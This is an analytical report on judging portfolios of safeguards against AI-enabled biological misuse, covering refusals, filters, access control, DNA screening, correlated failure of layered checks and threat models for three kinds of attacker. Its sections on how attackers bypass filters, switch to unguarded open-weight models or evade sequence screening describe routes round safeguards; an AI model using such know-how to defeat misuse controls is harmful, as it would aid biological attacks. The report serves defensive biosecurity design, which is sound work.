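# Portfolios of safeguards against AI misuse in biology: how to assess them together and choose among them

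## The problem and the safeguards available

Biologists use artificial intelligence to search the literature, plan experiments, design proteins and run laboratory robots. Someone who wants to cause harm with a pathogen or a toxin could use the same help, so AI companies, governments and suppliers of biological materials have proposed many safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, makes it more likely to be caught, or limits the harm if it succeeds. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to help culture a dangerous virus and a DNA manufacturer's check on a customer before filling an order.

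A portfolio is a set of safeguards chosen and judged by what they do together. The term is already in use. In January 2026 the research institute RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 people from AI research, industry, biosecurity and ethics to Washington to devise safeguards. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as a "diverse portfolio of mitigation strategies". The participants also recorded what the strategies depended on, how they might fail and what trade-offs they involved, all of which is needed to judge the strategies together.

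The harm in question is deliberate. Specialists call protection against it biosecurity, and keep the word biosafety for accidents in legitimate research.

### Dual use, and the kinds of AI involved

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge, methods and materials used in medicine can also be used in an attack. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict which viral variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Someone trying to cause harm would want the same predictions. Safeguards therefore seldom apply to something that is only dangerous, and most of them hinder legitimate researchers to some extent.

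Safeguards can make an AI less useful, and how much depends on the kind of AI. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from text on every subject and answers in ordinary language. It can explain a concept, draft a plan or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological AI tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, calls such tools "narrow but highly capable". A language model can stop discussing historical bioweapons attacks and lose little of its value. Restricting a biological tool removes more of its value, according to Batalis (2024) in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), because an attacker would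 exploit the same ability to understand and alter living systems that makes the tool useful.

Language models and biological tools also raise different concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from a consortium of AI companies, distinguishes between lowering the barriers to entry, which lets people with less training use existing methods, and raising the ceiling of harm, which lets experts make something worse than before. Language models are most obviously relevant to the first. For biological tools, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes a concern of the second kind, that they could be used to design transmissible agents capable of causing an epidemic or a pandemic. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation, though Chan and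 colleagues report that researchers have used biological models to generate working viruses that infect bacteria.

Language models and biological tools are also merging. An AI agent is a language model that can plan and operate other software, and agents can already choose and run some biological tools for users who could not do so alone. Testing the language model and the tool separately will miss what they can do together.

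Whether a safeguard can work often depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, block some, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring, revocation and output screening become unenforceable once the weights are public, because all three require the developer to control the deployment.

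Most biological AI tools are open-weight. Batalis attributes this to the academic groups that built many of them, which work in a culture that prizes openness and often lack the money to run a secure service. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 375 biological tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguard. It also cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential and found that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. According to Chan and colleagues, that study assessed only 57 tools in detail, so the percentages represent about 13 tools of concern, eight of them fully open.

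Language models show a similar split. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how often models refuse dangerous biological requests. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the best open-weight model refused less than half of them, while the strongest refusals came from a few hosted models. The paper estimates that hosted models are around four months ahead in capability, and concludes that their safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That is right for users who know about such open-weight models and can run them. Batalis notes that restrictions can still deter people who are less motivated, and those who do not realise they are asking for something harmful.

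### The stages between an intention and an attack

An attack takes many steps, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. Batalis's guide builds on this. It sets out the pathway from an idea to biological harm, divides it into a planning phase and a physical phase, and places beside each step the policies that could act there, so that a government can assemble measures along the whole pathway. In general terms the stages are these:

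- Planning: someone decides to pursue a biological weapon and settles on an aim. Good disease surveillance, and good methods for tracing an agent to its source, may deter people who expect to fail or to face arrest.
- Information: the person looks for methods, and in some cases designs or modifies an agent. Safeguards on language models and biological tools act here.
- Materials: the person needs equipment, supplies and biological material. Suppliers can check what a customer orders and who the customer is.
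- Laboratory work: someone has to produce and handle the agent. Firms that run experiments for paying clients can vet the clients and review the requests.
- Release: the agent reaches people. Before that moment, police and intelligence services can intervene; afterwards, early detection, treatment and public health measures can limit the spread.

Batalis draws the pathway as a straight line and acknowledges that this is a simplification. In real attempts, people whose experiments fail may go back to look for other methods or order other materials. They can also skip the design step, since dangerous pathogens already exist. The boundary between the information and laboratory phases is also becoming less clear, because AI agents have begun to control laboratory equipment, which extends AI assistance into the laboratory.

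As the pathway shows, a safeguard on AI can address little of the problem by itself. People could cause biological harm before these systems existed, and a measure that applies only to a chatbot does nothing about someone who never uses one. Outbreak preparedness and checks on materials apply whether or not the attacker had help from AI. Batalis also warns against neglecting measures that reduce risk while waiting for one that eliminates it. For example, controls based on a list of known pathogens miss new or unlisted agents but still lower the overall risk compared with having no controls.

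### Five families of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards into families by how they work, rather than by where they act on the pathway. The table gives one example from each family, with the Forum's July 2025 description of its use.

| Family | Plain example | On language models | On biological AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
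| Limits on capability | The developer leaves detailed pathogen-engineering protocols out of the training data | Common | Increasingly common, mainly as data filtering |
| Trained refusal | A chatbot declines a request for help with a bioweapon | Common | Only theorised |
| Detection and intervention | A separate program flags a dangerous request and blocks the answer | Common | Only theorised |
| Access control | Only researchers with a verified identity can use certain functions | Widely used | Widely used |
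| Measures outside the model | A DNA manufacturer checks the sequence and the customer before filling an order | Act whichever model the person used | Act whichever tool the person used |

The gap in the right-hand column has a technical cause. A language model can learn to recognise a harmful request because the wording often shows its purpose. A protein-design model receives a sequence or a structure instead. Developers do not agree on what would count as a dangerous output, and Chan and colleagues add that such models have no representation of intent on which to base a refusal. Safety for biological tools therefore depends more on access control and on measures outside the model.

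Every family of safeguards has known weaknesses. Filtering the training data can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may still infer some of what the developer removed. Refusal training changes how a model responds but does not remove the underlying capability. Monitoring flags innocent scientists and raises privacy questions. Identity checks slow honest users and can fail against stolen identities. Screening of DNA orders misses those placed with companies that don't screen. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a US framework that requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify customers and sequences. These requirements apply to suppliers and buyers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI used in the design.

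The Forum also groups safeguards by location: in the model's parameters, in the software around the model, or outside both. This grouping helps when a developer decides whether to release a model's weights. After an open release, the developer no longer controls the surrounding software, and anyone can try to remove the safeguards in the parameters by retraining the model. The release does not change safeguards outside the model and its software.

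All this supports using several safeguards at once, which security engineers call defence in depth. The Forum recommends layering imperfect safeguards that fail independently of one another. It does not say which combination is best, explaining that researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. Designers also have to establish that the safeguards fail independently, because two filters from different families may well miss the same request.

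### Terms for judging a set

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, by which steps, and where AI helps. The actor may be anyone from a lone novice to a state programme. The threat model has to be specific because a safeguard that stops one actor may be irrelevant to another. Batalis finds that policymakers lack a clear framework for deciding which biological outcomes are concerning, and that this makes it hard to rank threats or to design and test safeguards against them.

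A route is one way an actor can get through a step. Someone looking for information might use a hosted model, an open-weight model, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a step that get past the safeguards on it, and it depends heavily on which routes actors take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 attempts go through a hosted model whose safeguards stop nine in ten, and the other 20 go through an open-weight model with no safeguards. Eight of the 80 and all of the 20 get past, so the pass rate is 28 per cent. If the developer improves the hosted model's safeguards until they stop 99 in 100, the pass rate drops only to 20.8 per cent.

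Uplift is how much an AI system raises an actor's chance of success over what the actor could do without it. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the work of a group given a model with that of a group given only the internet. Legal and safety concerns rule out testing the real task, so researchers use harmless procedures that resemble it. The results so far depend on the task. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants, which Chan and colleagues review, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of the work, though it led to modest gains on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of digital tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The two results measure different things, so they cannot be placed on one scale. The laboratory result is also becoming outdated,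 since SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows biology benchmark scores still rising with each generation of models.

In 2025, before the evidence was settled, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards as a precaution. The general reason, according to Bengio and colleagues, was that major developers could not rule out that their new models might help novices make weapons. Such precaution is defensible when the possible harm is very large, but it gives a designer no estimate of how much risk a safeguard removes.

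Remaining risk is the risk with the safeguards in place, as a fraction of the risk without them. Risk is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, an actor might succeed once in 100 attempts unaided and three times in 100 with AI, with the same harm each time (these numbers are invented). A perfect safeguard on AI would return the actor to one in 100, so the remaining risk would be one third. No safeguard that acts only on AI can do better, because it can remove only the risk that AI adds. A check on materials that stops half of all attempts, aided or unaided, would alone leave a remaining risk of one half. The two together would leave one sixth, provided that the check works equally well on both kinds of attempt.

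Provisos like that one set the order of work for building or judging a portfolio. The first step is to examine how the safeguards interact, since a designer who assumes that their effects simply add up will misread all the later evidence. The next is to define the threat models, because pass rates and uplift cannot be interpreted without knowing whose attempts they describe. The designer can then gather evidence on each safeguard, specifying the route and actor for every figure, before testing the whole set against each threat model, looking for the routes it leaves open, and choosing what to build with the money and authority available. The portfolio will need revision while it is in use, because new models, tools and open-weight releases change the figures on which the choice was based.

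## How safeguards strengthen, weaken or bypass one another

People usually propose safeguards one at a time. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, by researchers at RAND, collected such proposals from earlier reports that typically covered one option or a small set. A result for a single safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks, is useful, but it doesn't show how much safer the filter would make a portfolio, because that depends on the other safeguards in place. The same filter might stop nine-tenths of the attempts that reach it in one portfolio and none of them in another, and in some cases it would make the portfolio less safe.

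Five interactions explain most of these differences. Safeguards can work in sequence, attackers can bypass them, one safeguard can depend on another, several can fail on the same attempts, and one can interfere with another. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### Layers in series

Two safeguards are in series when an attacker has to get past both. For example, someone who asks a hosted language model for help and then orders synthetic DNA has to get past the model's refusals and then the supplier's checks. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of attempts it fails to stop. If these two safeguards each have a miss rate of 10 per cent and fail independently, ten attempts in 100 get past the refusals and one gets past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

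The supplier's check would stop 90 of 100 attempts if it were the only safeguard. Behind the refusals, it stops the same 90% of the attempts that reach it, but only ten do, so it stops nine. A designer has to decide whether stopping nine attempts is worth the same cost as stopping 90. When the threat is a pandemic, it may well be, since the check still cuts the remaining risk tenfold.

Layering safeguards is attractive because the product of their failure probabilities shrinks very quickly as more are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, and harm occurs only when all ten fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. A single technique that fails one time in 100 would be far less safe than this set, even though it is far more reliable than any technique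 in it.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates is only correct for attempts that every layer can detect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an office assistant built on a language model. When a user types a malicious instruction directly, the model refuses 60 per cent of the time, an input filter catches 70 per cent and an output filter catches 50 per cent, so 6 per cent get through. When a user asks for documents he has no right to see, all three layers let every request through, and only a control on access to the documents stops him. The rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, but the same problem arises in biology, where an attempt that involves no order of synthetic DNA always gets past a supplier's check, however good the check is.

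### Displacement between parallel routes

Routes are in parallel when an attacker needs only one of them. A hosted language model and an open-weight one are parallel routes to the same information. Similarly, an attacker could order DNA from a supplier that screens its orders or make it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. Chan and colleagues warn that these machines could bypass sequence screening, customer verification and monitoring across orders all at once, because an outside supplier may never receive the complete sequence or have a chance to assess the user.

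An attacker who knows all the routes through a step and can use any of them will take the easiest, so the pass rate for the whole step is the pass rate of that route. If three routes let through 1, 10 and 60 per cent of attempts, the step lets through 60 per cent of this attacker's attempts. Tightening the two stricter routes does not lower that figure unless the third is tightened too.

Attackers who know less will spread across routes, but tighter safeguards may still cause them to switch. In the previous section's example, better safeguards on a hosted model lowered the pass rate from 28 to 20.8 per cent, assuming nobody switched routes. Suppose instead that half of the hosted model's 80 attempts shift to the unguarded open-weight model, which already receives 20. All 60 attempts on the open-weight model get past, along with 1 per cent of the 40 left on the hosted model, and the overall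 pass rate rises to 60.4 per cent.

That result is probably less perverse than it looks. The pass rate counts attempts but doesn't measure how much help each attacker gets, and an open-weight model that lags behind the best hosted ones may give less. Some people will also give up rather than learn to run a model themselves. How many switch to an open-weight model depends on their skill and persistence, so a designer who quotes a pass rate without specifying the actor leaves out the main thing that determines it.

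A person whom a chatbot turns away may also find an easier route through a specialised biological AI tool, which may have no comparable check. The Frontier Model Forum lists automated monitoring of such tools as only theorised.

### Complementary safeguards

Two safeguards on parallel routes can be worthless separately but valuable together. Suppose an attacker can order from either of two DNA suppliers, and neither screens orders. Adding screening at only one achieves nothing against an attacker willing to use the other, so an assessor who considered each supplier's screening separately would reject both proposals. But if both suppliers screen, each with a miss rate of 10 per cent, and the attacker tries only one, the chance that the order gets through falls from 100 to 10 per cent.

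A safeguard can also be valuable because others rely on it. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential layer for biological models, because the later safeguards depend on it. Suppose identity checks turn away 30 of 100 attempts and monitoring stops 80 per cent of the other 70, so 14 get through. If the developer drops access control by publishing the weights, it can no longer monitor use either, and all 100 get through. Removing access control therefore lets through 86 more attempts, although the identity checks directly stopped only 30.

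DNA suppliers' checks on sequences and customers are a third example. Suppliers often can't tell from a sequence alone whether an order is suspicious, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want the same material as an attacker. They can't tell from the customer's identity alone either. With both, they can ask whether this customer has a plausible reason for this order. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the two checks, and add that suppliers who share information could notice repeated suspicious activity that no single supplier would see. Such sharing depends on suppliers keeping records.

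Complementary safeguards need a working connection to one another. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), a paper on language models used in biology, identifies gaps at the interfaces between data curation, safety training, enforcement during use and adversarial testing, and attributes some successful attacks to defences deployed in isolation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict their surroundings, similarly argues that alarms must arrive in time and reach someone with the authority to intervene. In a biological portfolio, an AI company's warning about a user does little if nobody can close the account, and it doesn't help a DNA supplier who never receives it.

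### Correlated failure

The arithmetic for layers in series assumed that the two safeguards fail independently. They may instead tend to miss the same attempts. The correlation coefficient φ (the Greek letter phi) measures that tendency for two outcomes that are each either a miss or a catch. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the safeguards miss exactly the same attempts. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

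joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ would be the joint miss rate if the two outcomes were independent. Everything after the plus sign is the covariance, which measures how much they vary together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the same rule in general form, as a product plus a covariance, for AI models that write software and AI models that check it.

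For two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attempts, the square root is 0.09. If their correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 1 per cent with no correlation. The table shows how the added filter contributes less as the correlation rises.

| Correlation φ | Both filters miss | Share of attempts reaching the added filter that it stops |
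|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Tested alone, the added filter stops 90 per cent of attempts in every row. At a correlation of 0.5, however, it adds only as much protection to the portfolio as an independent check that misses 55 per cent of attempts. An independent check that misses 30 per cent would add much more.

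φ cannot reach 1 when two filters have different miss rates, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two. With miss rates of 10 and 30 per cent, for example, the highest possible φ is about 0.51. Small correlations matter more as filters improve. Two filters that each miss half of all attempts jointly miss 25 per cent if they are independent and 27.5 per cent if φ is 0.1, a small increase. If each filter misses only 1 per cent, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 0.01 to about 0.11 per cent, roughly an elevenfold increase.

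Two filters can have correlated misses even if the people who build them have no contact, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. Suppose that one attempt in ten is hard, and that each filter misses 55 per cent of the hard attempts and 5 per cent of the rest. Each filter then misses 10 per cent overall. If their misses were fully independent, both filters would miss 1 per cent of attempts. But even if they are independent only within each group, both miss 3.25 per cent, because the misses cluster on the hard attempts. Ghanem credits this explanation to the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee, and argues that AI models with overlapping training data also classify similar things as normal.

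Safeguards in biology may share a weakness because they use the same method. Chan and colleagues trace several apparently separate limitations of DNA screening to one cause: screeners compare sequences with known hazards instead of assessing what a sequence would do. For example, the developer of a protein-design tool might check the tool's outputs against a list of known hazards, and a DNA supplier might check orders against a similar list. Both checks would probably pass the same unlisted sequence, even though different organisations run them at different stages.

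Safeguards may also share a weakness because of who the attacker is. An insider, such as an employee of a legitimate laboratory, has a genuine identity, an approved account and a credible reason for an order. Identity checks at an AI company, a DNA supplier and a laboratory may therefore all fail together against an insider, even if they fail for largely separate reasons against a stranger. A designer needs a value of φ for each threat model, because a value measured on one kind of attacker may be wrong for another.

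### Evidence that separately built systems fail together

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems themselves behave safely. If the ten techniques in their example all fail under the same conditions, the chance of harm is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. They conclude that developers should sometimes prioritize a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as others, and should proceed more cautiously if their techniques' failures are highly correlated.

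To see how much the weaknesses of alignment techniques overlap, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods, including training on human feedback, shared five of the seven weaknesses. Other techniques had different weaknesses, and one pair had almost none in common. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their table shows whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition but not how often it would fail, so it can't be used to calculate φ. It also doesn't cover filters against misuse. A portfolio designer can still use the method, which is to list the conditions that would defeat each safeguard and look for conditions that recur.

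Software engineers have measured how much the failures of redundant programs overlap. Engineers had long protected equipment by duplicating parts, which works well because hardware parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that software instead fails because of design faults, so redundancy helps only to the extent that different versions fail on different occasions. A misuse filter doesn't wear out either, and an attempt that exploits a flaw in its design may succeed repeatedly.

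One proposed remedy was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether the versions would fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, without communicating with one another, wrote programs from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran the programs on a million random test cases and found that versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

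The finding has since held up with AI coding agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave agents the original specification and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of a million test cases, but this happened on 429. Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake that several agents made in several languages. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

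Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removed most of the failures that occurred in only one program but left those that programs shared, and designers should expect the same from layers of safeguards.

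*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of combining programs. It used twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30 per cent. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

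These percentages shouldn't be used directly in a biosecurity calculation. A majority vote needs most versions to be right, while a series of safeguards stops an attempt if any one of them catches it. The software tests also used random or prepared inputs, whereas an attacker chooses his inputs. If the filters share weaknesses, an attacker who searches for attempts that defeat one will also find attempts that defeat the others, so random testing probably understates how correlated the filters' failures would be under attack. Many misuse filters are language models, and Ghanem cites research on many pairs of models in which errors became more correlated as the models became more capable.

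Given this evidence, designers should change their default and assume some correlation between similar safeguards until tests on the pair suggest otherwise. Ghanem regards the use of different vendors as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and may build on the same base models. Ghanem also recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. Checks of different kinds are more promising. An identity check and a text classifier use different information, so wording that fools the classifier doesn't help someone pass the identity check.

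Testing is of limited use when the tolerable failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent for software that must almost never fail. If two filters jointly miss 1 per cent of attempts, 1,000 test attempts will produce about ten joint misses, enough for a rough estimate. If they jointly miss one in a million, the same test will almost certainly produce none, and the tester cannot distinguish this pair from one a hundred times worse. A claim that several layers together reduce risk to one in a billion therefore rests on an argument for why the layers should fail independently, and reviewers should examine that argument rather than the multiplication of failure rates.

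### Interference

Some safeguards reduce the effect of others. The simplest cause is false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones because almost everyone who asks an AI system about biology is honest. Suppose a company receives 100,000 biology requests a day, ten of them malicious, and a filter flags 90 per cent of the malicious requests and 1 per cent of the honest ones. Reviewers then receive nine malicious requests and about 1,000 honest ones. If they have time to read only 500, chosen at random, they will find four or five of the nine on average.

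Now the company adds another filter with the same error rates, independent of the existing one, and sends reviewers everything that either filter flags. The queue grows to about 2,000 requests and contains nearly all ten malicious ones, but the reviewers still read only 500 and now find two or three. Adding the filter has almost halved the number of attackers caught, even though the filter performs very well on its own.

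The company could instead send reviewers only the requests that both filters flag. That would leave about ten honest requests and eight malicious ones, few enough for the reviewers to read them all. In practice, the filters would probably raise false alarms about many of the same virologists, so the queue would be longer. Even so, the rule for combining two filters can matter more than the quality of either. Reviewers could also rank the flags and read the most serious first, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

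Filters that automatically block requests place the burden of errors on users instead of reviewers. In the office example by Darapaneni and colleagues, input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests. That figure, too, follows from assumed error rates, but it shows that more legitimate requests are blocked as a designer adds filters.

An honest researcher who meets repeated refusals may switch to an open-weight model that answers. This indirectly weakens the portfolio, because the hosted model's developer can no longer monitor the work, and the less guarded model gains skilled users who may improve it and recommend it to colleagues. The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show how many researchers would switch. A company could find out by tracking how many verified biologists stop using its service after a refusal.

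A safeguard can also make people less careful. Ghanem reviews research in which experts who supervised reliable automation gradually stopped checking it properly. A reviewer who sees a classifier's verdict before reading a request may adopt that verdict and so repeat the classifier's mistakes. If reviewers record their own judgement first, their mistakes depend less on the classifier's.

### Comparison with defence in depth

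A sceptic could call all this defence in depth under another name, because specialists in it already know that layers should differ. *Towards Safe World Models* describes defence in depth as "not simple duplication" and calls for safeguards that draw on partly independent observations, models and authority. Dung and Mai also present their argument about shared failures as advice on doing defence in depth well.

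Much of the objection is right. The formula for correlated failure won't surprise anyone who applies defence in depth carefully, and the portfolio view has no mathematics of its own. The two approaches differ in how a designer should treat a proposed safeguard. Defence in depth is an instruction to add layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as a core principle of risk management and describes growing use of safety-trained models together with filters on inputs and outputs. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of protections for AI agents, the limitations of one layer are a reason to protect other stages as well, not to omit the layer. That is sensible advice when an extra layer has few drawbacks, but it gives a designer no basis for rejecting one.

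Assessing safeguards as a portfolio means estimating how much a proposed safeguard would change the result for the whole set, and accepting that the change may be too small to justify adding it. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, 80 go through a hosted model whose filter misses 10 per cent and 20 go through an unguarded open-weight model, so 28 get past. The designer can add only one more safeguard. A second filter on the hosted model would also miss 10 per cent, and its misses would have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first. A check at DNA suppliers would miss 40 per cent, but it would apply whichever model the attacker used and fail independently of the filter.

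With the second filter, 5.5 per cent of the 80 hosted attempts (4.4) get through, as do all 20 of the others, for a total of 24.4. With the suppliers' check instead, 40 per cent of the original 28 get through, or 11.2. The suppliers' check reduces the total far more, even though it looks much worse when tested alone. Both additions fit the principle of defence in depth, and a designer with more money might eventually buy both. But if the second filter also flooded the reviewers with false alarms, a designer assessing the portfolio as a whole would reject it even if it were free.

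The phrase "defence in depth" also suggests walls around a single position, which makes it easy to count the safeguards and overlook a route that bypasses them. A security expert would look for such a route anyway, but a government or company working through a list of recommended layers might not, so the difference between the approaches has practical consequences for them.

### When it is enough to judge safeguards singly

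Designers can make many decisions without studying interactions, which takes time and data. The simplest case is a choice between two versions of a safeguard that work in the same way, when the rest of the portfolio stays fixed. If one DNA screening program catches more hazards than another at the same cost and with no more false alarms, the supplier can usually choose it without modelling the whole portfolio. The exception is when the better program more closely resembles another safeguard, because the portfolio may already catch the extra hazards.

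Multiplying separate estimates is adequate when safeguards are weak or have little in common. As the earlier example showed, a correlation of 0.1 hardly changes the result for two safeguards that each miss half of all attempts. Measures that limit the harm from an outbreak are also fairly easy to judge alone. If faster vaccination would halve the deaths from any outbreak, it halves the remaining risk however well the other safeguards work. This holds as long as the threat does not change, and would fail if the other safeguards mostly stopped the attacks that vaccines handle well.

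Testing a safeguard on its own can also rule it out. A layer added to a series cannot stop more attempts than it would stop alone, because the other layers only reduce the number that reach it. If its effect alone would not justify its cost, its effect in the series won't either. This reasoning does not apply to complementary safeguards, such as screening at one of two suppliers or access control that makes monitoring possible. A designer should check for such dependencies before rejecting a safeguard.

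Assessing safeguards one at a time is least reliable when attackers can switch routes, when several safeguards rely on the same data or method, when one team reviews the alarms from all of them, or when a very low risk estimate comes from multiplying many small probabilities.

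## Writing the threat models

The miss rates and correlations in the previous section depend on who is attacking, so a designer has to describe the attackers before collecting figures. "A terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon" is too vague to help, because it leaves open whether the terrorist needs to buy DNA, and so whether a supplier's check would have any effect.

### What to write down

A usable threat model has six entries: the actor, the actor's aim, the skills and resources available, the step where AI helps, the alternatives to that help, and the scale of harm if the attempt succeeds. The February 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public example of a similar approach. For each threat, it covers the actor and the weapon, the role of AI, the possible damage and its likelihood, and why the threat is a priority.

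The attacker's alternatives to using AI are the easiest entry in a threat model to leave out, but nobody can estimate uplift without them. Anthropic says that how much of an attack's damage to attribute to AI depends partly on what the attacker would otherwise have done. Someone who would have found the same method in a textbook gains little from a chatbot's answer, however dangerous it looks.

The entry on AI's role should state how much help the actor is assumed to need, and for how long, so that critics can challenge the assumption. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore worries less about brief lapses in its filters than about ways around them that work on every relevant question without making the answers worse. Brief lapses would matter much more if a novice could get a complete plan in one session and carry it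 out unaided, which Anthropic admits it can't rule out.

A threat model should state the scale of harm as a number of deaths, because two people who agree on "ten times COVID-19" may be planning for very different events. RAND (2026) proposes a strategy for AI and biosecurity that concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, puts confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million, which implies a threshold of about 70 million. Anthropic's report quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths, which would put the threshold as high as 130 million.

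One threat model can cover several routes. For the threat of novices making known weapons, Anthropic lists variants in which the actor finds a way past the filters, buys one, abuses a trusted customer's access or steals the model. Such lists are rarely complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not run on the contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. None of the variants Anthropic published in its February list mentions contractors, though it withheld one variant.

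### Three actors

The table gives the six entries for each of three actors. Later sections test the portfolio against these actors. The descriptions are deliberately general, and a designer with access to intelligence reports could make them more specific.

| Entry | Lone novice | Skilled small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person working alone | A few people, at least one with relevant research experience | A government body with professional staff |
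| Aim | Mass casualties, using a known agent | Mass casualties, using a known or modified agent | Military or covert advantage |
| Skills and resources | Basic scientific education, little laboratory experience, little money | Good laboratory skills with gaps; money for equipment | Specialist teams, secure laboratories, its own supplies |
| Where AI helps | Finding and understanding methods, correcting mistakes | Filling gaps in expertise, design, saving time | Speeding up research and design |
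| Alternatives | The internet, textbooks, an open-weight model, a non-biological weapon | Its own knowledge, open-weight biological tools, a new recruit | Its own scientists and its own AI models |
| Scale of harm | Usually none, because the attempt fails; at worst a pandemic | From a local outbreak to a pandemic | Potentially the largest, including by accident |

The same safeguard can affect the three actors very differently. A DNA supplier's check may stop the novice but only delay a group that can invent a plausible customer, and it has no effect on a state that makes its own DNA.

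The actors also differ in how likely they are to attack. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that states have traditionally been a considerable source of biological risk, above all the Soviet Union with its huge weapons programme. But it considers large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term, because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone attackers have tried more often, with limited success because the work is so difficult. If AI made the work easier, these attackers could succeed more often. AI would do much less to change a government's reasons for not using a weapon it can already make.

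### Three kinds of AI-related risk

RAND divides the risks from AI in biology into three kinds. The first, "bioweapons uplift", is help that lowers the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a weapon. The second, circumvention, is help in getting past the controls on materials. The third, novelty, is the use of AI tools to design agents that do not exist in nature. RAND defines "uplift" more narrowly than this report did earlier, since help of any of these kinds can raise an actor's chance of success.

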